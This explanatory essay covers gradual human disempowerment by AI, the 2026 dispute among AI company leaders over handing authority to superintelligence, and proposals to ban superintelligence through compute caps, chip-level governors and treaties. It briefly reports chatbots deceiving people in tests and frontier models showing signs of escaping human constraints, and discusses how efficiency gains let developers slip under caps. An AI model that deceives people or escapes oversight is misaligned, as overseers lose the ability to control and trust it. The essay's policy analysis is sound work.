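The "race to replace" could do great harm even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, without the loss of control that Anthony Aguirre warns about in superintelligence or the failures considered in the race models. Governments and companies have treated ordinary people well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do all that work, the people in charge would have one less reason to keep everyone else prosperous, educated and free, and ordinary people would have fewer ways to make them do so.

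### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people influence markets, governments and other large systems in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy, and without trying because these systems would stop working without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that lacked it. They define disempowerment as losing the ability to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

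In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and by one estimate about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers for over a century. A bookkeeper can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because someone pays her for her own work. If AI did all these jobs, including the bookkeeper's, most of the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what she wants. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers could do without the strikers.

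Besides competition between firms, other pressures favor replacing workers with AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. In addition to the tax bias that Acemoglu describes, employers face minimum-wage and safety rules when they hire people and few equivalent rules when they use AI. People also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes it easier for AI to take them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. One of their charts, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, shows wages rising at first and collapsing before automation is complete. If that is right, a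 few years of good wages would not prove that people are safe.

Their account of culture borrows from the study of evolution. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with their communities, which limited the harm it could do. Once AI systems write, recommend and even consume cultural works, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without healthy human followers. An early example is Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies would adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mostly because people found it entertaining and shared it, so it provides little evidence about how a culture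 would work without them.

States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials and judges who apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues credit this dependence with much of the growth of public education and voting rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the police might disobey. An automated force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before anyone gathered. Elections might go on as usual, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

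### Why one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people expect to keep these systems in check, such as government regulation of markets and public pressure on governments, can also do damage. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence legislators and public attitudes. A company that replaces its workers with AI can likewise spend some of the savings on lobbying for rules that favour automation and on persuading the public to accept it. If it succeeds, it can replace more workers, which gives it more to spend on lobbying and persuasion.

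Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can buy what they need again, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on taxing their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state leverage over citizens, who have lost their economic leverage over it. Similarly, a government that protects citizens from AI propaganda gains power over what they read. Dependence on the state is a serious problem for proposals that offer the public income without control, because a later government could stop the payments and people could no longer use strikes or tax revolts to resist.

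Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this loss of power. Their suggestions begin with measurements, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

The argument rests on a chain of reasoning rather than a statistical forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. AI's progress was not interrupted in the nearly two years after Kulveit and colleagues published, but their argument also depends on AI outcompeting people in almost every role. If some valuable work still needed people, those workers would keep some leverage and could perhaps use it on behalf of everyone else.

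### States that live on oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their revenue comes from rents on a resource, usually oil. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would put other governments, and large companies, in a similar position. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

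A strike gives people less leverage over a government that doesn't depend on taxing their work. If a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on work, a month-long general strike costs it about 5 per cent of a year's revenue. If AI companies provide nearly all the revenue and taxes on work provide only 6 per cent, the same strike costs 0.5 per cent, and the government can wait for the strikers to give up. Such a government also gets very little revenue from educating the strikers' children.

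Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. The World Bank estimates that 73.5 per cent of people there lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because Congo has also suffered years of war and untapped minerals bring in no money. Drago and Laine take a better comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small entourage kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

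So resource wealth alone does not determine how a government treats its people. Eibl and Hertog think rulers mainly want to stay in power, and that Gulf monarchs, above all Oman's, built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. That explanation fits Drago and Laine's theory quite well, but it also means that people who contribute little to the budget can win generous treatment if their rulers fear them.

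The evidence on whether resource wealth weakens democracy is mixed. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already highly democratic did not. Haber and Menaldo (2011), who followed individual countries over long periods, found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears from about 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken over oil income that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, the danger to democracy grows when the government receives the money, and proposals for the state to collect the profits of AI may carry a similar risk.

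Norway is the usual exception. Its sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil income and is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians have one of the highest standards of living in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It already had a competent civil service, little corruption, working courts and a press that watched the government, and these institutions determined how the oil money was used.

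But Norway has faced only part of the problem. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and most of the rest comes from an economy in which Norwegians work. Its experience shows that a strong democracy can manage a large income that citizens did not earn, but not whether democracy would survive if the government hardly needed citizens' work.

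### Whether the comparison carries over to AI

Drago and Laine see similarities between AI and oil. Both take enormous capital to exploit, a few companies and states control them, and both can produce revenue without the work of most of the population. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the workers to staff them, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI and robots could eventually do that work too. The threat of revolt, which helped the people of Oman, would also put much less pressure on a ruler with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

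Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, who earn their money elsewhere. If AI made people poor everywhere, companies would run short of customers. Drago and Laine answer that companies and states could trade with each other, and that rich owners could direct production towards their own projects, such as colonising Mars. That might be possible eventually, but supermarkets, airlines and banks would lose their customers long before then. They would have the motive and the money to lobby against such a change. Oil also often enriches governments whose institutions were already weak. The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States, which was a democracy long before it had an AI industry, although China, the other main competitor, is not a democracy.

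Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and they would treat a revenue breakdown that looks more like an oil state's as a warning sign. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. By this measure, rich countries were still far from resembling oil states, although a government could become dependent on AI companies in other ways, for example by using their systems in its army and tax office.

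### Labour's share of income

Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country. This share has declined over the past few decades. The 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give is not comparable, because it comes from a dataset that also counts part of what self-employed people earn.

Labour's share of income should fall if AI is replacing workers, but it can also fall for other reasons. American workers' share began to fall around 2000, long before chatbots, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. The AI boom can also lower the share before AI replaces anyone, by raising the profits of chip makers. Total pay can rise even as the share falls. If the economy grows by 4 per cent while labour's share falls from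 51 to 50 per cent, total pay rises by about 2 per cent.

Labour's share also does not directly measure political power. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and to track how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Until someone does, labour's share is a reason to pay attention, but no one can use it to measure how far disempowerment has progressed.

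### Pensioners, votes and cheap AI

Democracies already support many people who do no paid work, including children, disabled people and pensioners. Pensioners do especially well because they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their payments. People who lost their jobs to AI could still vote and might well be a majority. One reply is that today's pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions, expect to claim one themselves and can strike to defend it. Nobody has yet seen a majority with no economic role defend its income against a small minority that produces everything. Still, pensioners show that people who do no paid work can win support because they need it and are numerous, which Drago and Laine's simplest claims about incentives leave out.

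The law also doesn't weigh votes by what voters produce. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. Pessimists reply that democracy depends on the masses being useful. A president who ignores an election needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and if machines did their work, nobody could refuse. This is a good reason to worry about automated armies, but it doesn't fully explain why leaders in established democracies leave office. Most leave because they and their supporters accept the rules, without testing whether soldiers would obey an order to keep them in power.

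Drago and Laine's claim is about the long run, and they admit that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all societies towards rigid hierarchy and that industry later rewarded states with educated and fairly free populations. Much therefore depends on when voters act. While they still have economic leverage, they could use it to secure rights, public shareholdings or limits on automated policing, and those protections might last. If they waited until AI had taken most jobs, they would have to rely on the goodwill of the people they were trying to restrain.

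Cheap AI might also give citizens more power. A tenant could get legal advice that only her landlord could afford before, and a small campaign group could check a whole government budget. Drago and Laine propose building AI that helps people do their work, spreading it widely, and in the long run giving everyone control over AI of their own. They borrow a historical parallel from McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. But an AI lawyer won't help the tenant much if her landlord has more and better ones, so whether AI spreads power as iron did depends on how good ordinary people's systems are compared with those of governments and large companies.

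Some people would accept a loss of relative power. European aristocrats lost much of theirs during the Industrial Revolution, and many still lived comfortably while everyone else gained. But their power passed to other people, who used it to demand votes and better wages. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, nearly everyone would lose power as the aristocrats did, and it would pass to AI systems or the few people who owned them.

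### The dispute of November 2026

People could lose power in this way without anyone choosing it. In November 2026, however, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever deliberately hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had raised the subject in a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. He said that people in the industry accept this future because they feel it is inevitable, and he urged his audience to reject it. When OpenAI published the lecture on its website as *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) noted that the views were his own. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes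 the same resignation in an employee of a large AI laboratory, who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option.

The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November, when Axios published Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills explains that, in their view, refusing to let AI prevent disasters becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably do so better than any person. Supporters compare this with giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

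Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued in a February interview that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend, though society will need time to adapt. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

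Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks that letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug is often desirable and will save many lives. He would still consider slowing or stopping some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI from building its successors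 without enough human supervision.

He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who has signed the Declaration, agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*.

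Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Most of the remarks Mills quoted concern particular tasks, which is consistent with the distinction Amodei draws. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with that distinction. It describes AI systems distributing resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, which sounds more like governing. However, he offered this as one possible economy and suggested that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

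On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), commenting in the same paper, considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal is weaker than the Declaration's prohibition, because OpenAI intends to keep building smarter systems in the meantime.

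Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they reject handing society over to AI, but all three work for companies that build systems to do people's work. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a problem for all three, because a government that automates its tax office, its police and the drafting of its laws may leave its citizens with little say in how it governs, even though it has handed over only tasks. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, goes further and argues that replacing people with machines is itself incompatible with a democratic approach to AI, since nobody voted for it. Nobody voted for the personal computer either, but people who disliked its effects could still strike, vote and find other work. If AI took away most of that leverage, a vote held after people had been replaced would come too late.

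## Prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees

The Declaration's signatories would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. To turn this into law, legislators would have to decide exactly what to ban, who could end the ban and how to catch anyone who broke it.

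### From the Superintelligence Statement to the Declaration

Nearly all the wording of this proposal comes from the Superintelligence Statement, a single sentence that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the reasons for it, ranging from lost jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. More than 50,000 people had signed the Statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. A signatory writing in Asia Times stresses that the Statement calls for a global ban, not another temporary pause like the one in the Institute's 2023 letter.

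The Statement requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely", while the Declaration requires a consensus that it "can be done safely". This small difference could matter in a statute, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still expect companies in a hurry to skip it. That would meet the Declaration's condition but not the Statement's. The drafters may not have intended any difference.

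### What a law would have to define

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar summarized their bill in early September 2026 in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The ban in that summary included any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The leading models of 2026 already match most people at a broad range of written tasks, so this wording might have banned products already on sale. The bill they introduced on 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This definition is narrower, but it doesn't specify which humans the system has to beat, and an AI could outperform the average adult at most tasks while still losing to a specialist in every one of them.

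A stricter definition can instead be too narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read literally, this would exempt a system far better than people at everything except, say, judging poetry. But the treaty doesn't rely on the definition for enforcement, and would halt progress well before anyone reached superintelligence.

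The bill's second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No regulator can test for that directly, so the bill also bans systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Chatbots already deceive people in some tests, so the new regulator would have to decide what level of deception to prohibit.

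The meaning of "broad scientific consensus" is even less settled. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. A regulator could lift the ban immediately if it counted the other 62 per cent as a consensus, but might never lift it if it required near-unanimity. Many of the people who know most about the technology work for the companies that a ban would restrain, so whether there is a consensus could depend on which experts are consulted.

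*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also does not explain how to recognise strong public buy-in. A March 2026 Future of Life Institute poll of 1,004 likely US voters, published with the Declaration, found that 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The poll is evidence of support for a ban, but it does not establish whether a later poll, a referendum or an act of Congress would be enough to end one. It also leaves out people in other countries, who would share the risk.

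The existing plans differ on who could end the ban. Sanders and Casar would make theirs permanent, with no certification process, so a later Congress would have to repeal it. Someone who hopes for safe superintelligence one day could therefore sign the Declaration but oppose their bill. Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, in charge of their treaty. Anthony Aguirre would let an international agency relax the limits if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

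### Counting computation

Capability is hard to define, so most plans also regulate training compute, which is easier to count. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to perform them. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a cap of 10^27 operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) on all the computation behind any AI output. That was more than developers had used to train any model at the time. Aguirre would also limit AI systems to running at 10^20 operations per second. Developers would have to report any model that passed 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 per second.

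Aguirre estimates that performing 10^18 operations per second takes roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of its newer B200s, which cost about $5 million. A cluster at the speed cap would be a hundred times larger, with about $500 million worth of B200s. Training on it at full speed would reach 10^27 operations in about 116 days.

The total would include preparing the data, fine-tuning the model and training any larger model whose outputs helped train it. Without this rule, a developer could split one illegal training run into several legal ones.

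Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* set out how a government might enforce the caps. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 operations, and could withdraw the request if other countries refused to take similar steps. Within about a year, companies would have to register every run above 10^25 in a federal database. Large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive records of their use. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would receive reports directly from the chips and could raise or lower the caps.

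The permissions would depend on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. An inspector can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. The governor could also license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip would stop until it received a new licence. Other controls could let a chip connect only to chips on an approved list. Aguirre thinks existing chips could support a first version, but a more robust one would need new hardware. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he calls for a major government programme to develop it.

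Such a system is more practical than it sounds because so few companies make advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. The register also has a partial precedent in a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

The plans differ greatly over where to draw the line.

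| Plan | Training operations | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Draft US–China treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| Draft US–China treaty | 10^24 | Ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10^25 | Pause, then a federal charter |
| Aguirre's 2025 essay | 10^25 | Reporting and registration |
| Aguirre's 2025 essay | 10^27 | Ban |

Scher and colleagues would ban training above a thousandth of Aguirre's level. Their limit is lower than the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both already available in 2025. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on the same scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

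### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A cap on computation limits capability less over time, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has recently improved about sixfold a year. The table shows how these rates would reduce the computation needed for a system that requires 10^27 operations today.

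| Years from now | Operations needed, 2.5-fold yearly gain | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a developer could build the same system in two years with a thirty-sixth of the computation. In less than three years, the developer would no longer have to report the system under Aguirre's plan, and in less than four, the system would fall below even the draft treaty's limit. Training that takes $500 million worth of chips today would take about $14 million worth in two years, or about $7 million if chips also became 30 per cent cheaper each year, the historical rate that Aguirre cites.

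This is already a problem for Aguirre's cap. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Aguirre published his cap in March 2025. If algorithms improved sixfold a year after that, 10^26 operations in December 2026 would achieve as much as about 2.3 × 10^27 would have when he published it. On that estimate, Anthropic could have passed the capability level at which Aguirre wanted to stop while using less than a tenth of the computation his cap allowed.

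That calculation is rough. The sixfold figure is an average, and efficiency may have improved more for some tasks than for others. Kaplan's figure may also leave out computation that Aguirre would count, such as the training of older models that helped to produce data for newer ones. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered most Claude models, not all, so the largest could have used more. But the error would have to be very large for a fixed cap of 10^27 to work.

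### The proponents' answers

Aguirre anticipated the problem, so his proposal lets an international agency lower the cap. To hold capability steady against sixfold gains, the agency would have to cut the cap to a sixth every year. Governments would have to agree to each cut, and companies could no longer repeat training runs that had been legal the year before. The cap would also start to affect much smaller clusters of chips. Aguirre admits that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small" and limits on computation could eventually become irrelevant.

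A cap might also slow improvement in algorithms, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A law that limited a laboratory's total computation, and not just its largest training run, could therefore slow progress more than the table suggests. But AI systems do a growing share of the research, and they might find ways to make progress with fewer or smaller experiments.

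Limits on the computation used to run AI would provide a second barrier. Even if someone stole a superintelligence or trained one with little computation, it might need a lot to think quickly or run many copies of itself. Aguirre's limit applies to systems of connected AI models, so a group of cooperating agents would count as one system. But a regulator would have to discover that the agents were cooperating, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed to run systems as well as to train them.

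A third answer is to test what a system can do. Aguirre grades systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable only in its own field. Systems strong in one of these respects would face light rules. A developer that wanted to train a system strong in all three would first need a national authority to approve its safety plan, however little computation it expected to use. *A Better Path for AI* keeps both capability rules and computation rules. Grading systems by capability deals with efficient algorithms, but it brings back the problem of definition that made computation attractive as a measure. A developer also can't test a system before it exists, so the authority would have to rely on forecasts.

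OpenAI has suggested something between the two. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A better algorithm lowers the loss without using more computation, so a limit on loss would cover gains that a cap on computation misses. But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

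Scher and colleagues would go further and prohibit some research. If states stopped work on algorithms that lead towards superintelligence, the limits on computation would last much longer. They compare this prohibition with existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and want it to be as narrow as possible. Algorithms are harder to restrict, since a researcher can work one out on an ordinary computer and publish it in a few pages. Of all the answers, this one deals most directly with sixfold gains, but it would also do the most damage to scientific freedom.

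### The bills and the White House

Congress has not passed any of the bans or pauses proposed in 2026. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. Its findings quote the Superintelligence Statement. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers and the public, and protecting communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage. One of those laws would have to state that it ends the moratorium. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

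A moratorium of this kind would give Congress leverage over the industry, but it is a blunt way to prevent superintelligence. It would also block new data centres that served only harmless tools, and developers could still improve their algorithms in existing ones. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

The Sanders–Casar bill of September targets superintelligence more directly. Besides the permanent ban, it would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules, and developers would then need a charter from the department. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A hostile administration could prolong the pause by not filling posts, or end it early by issuing weak rules. Casar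 stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that current employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to the gamble. Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

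Others who worry about superintelligence were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with pushing Congress to act but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Some in the industry objected to a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues' estimates give this objection some support, since they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if only the US paused. Casar replied that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk. He is right about other industries, but his reply does not address the concern about China. The bill tries to address it by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

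President Trump opposes these proposals. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his rejection of a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Aguirre's *Control Inversion* tries to refute essentially that belief. Cappelletti judged that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass with the White House opposed and Republicans in control of Congress. Elizabeth Warren's endorsement of a pause, a week before the bill appeared, did not change that. Both of Sanders's bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first.

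A 2025 bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to the text on congress.wiki, officials would also plan how to prevent or manage superintelligence, potentially through nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. The bill would leave the decision about a ban until after the tests.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

If the leading companies want to slow down, as Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said in September, they could in principle do so without waiting for Congress. But US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers may then pay more and get less. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe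 work.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, since competitors can usually make similar statements, or even similar decisions, if each acts independently. Even a weak case can make a company's lawyers wary of further joint meetings.

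In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' answers to a question about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give cover to companies that wanted to keep prices high or exclude smaller rivals, which would worry both economists and the Declaration's signatories. Regulators can use guidance to tell companies which kinds of cooperation the government wouldn't challenge, but guidance doesn't stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did.

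So far, companies have tried to cooperate without an agreement. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt limits individually, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This openness helps each company see whether its rivals are slowing down, but it doesn't require any of them to slow down if the others don't.

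A law that applied to every company would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal limit is not a conspiracy and companies are allowed to lobby for such a law together. Amodei now wants such a law, and his second essay on pacing AI proposes five elements for federal legislation, including audits, evaluators placed inside companies, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human involvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but considers even the best practices that Anthropic presents as a model for the industry "woefully inadequate". Amodei's plan falls short of the Declaration because it would slow progress towards superintelligence but not prohibit superintelligence.

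### China and the problem of verification

Two Chinese statements in November 2026 cast doubt on the usual assumption among opponents of a ban that China would never join one. The country's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a ‘safety valve’* (2026) on the news site ifeng. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet.

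The essay is evidence that party theorists take the danger seriously, which supports Aguirre's claim that China's rulers have their own reasons to avoid losing control. But neither statement commits China to stop at any particular point. A government can fear superintelligence and still hope to build a version it controls. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September gave American politicians a chance to ask for more. Sanders wanted a ban, while the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

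In any treaty, each side would want proof that the other was not secretly training a superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system in which American and Chinese auditors would inspect monitoring equipment in each other's data centres, and other auditors would watch the chip factories to make sure that new chips went to audited sites. The plan's supporters believe this would let the United States account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and China for almost all of America's.

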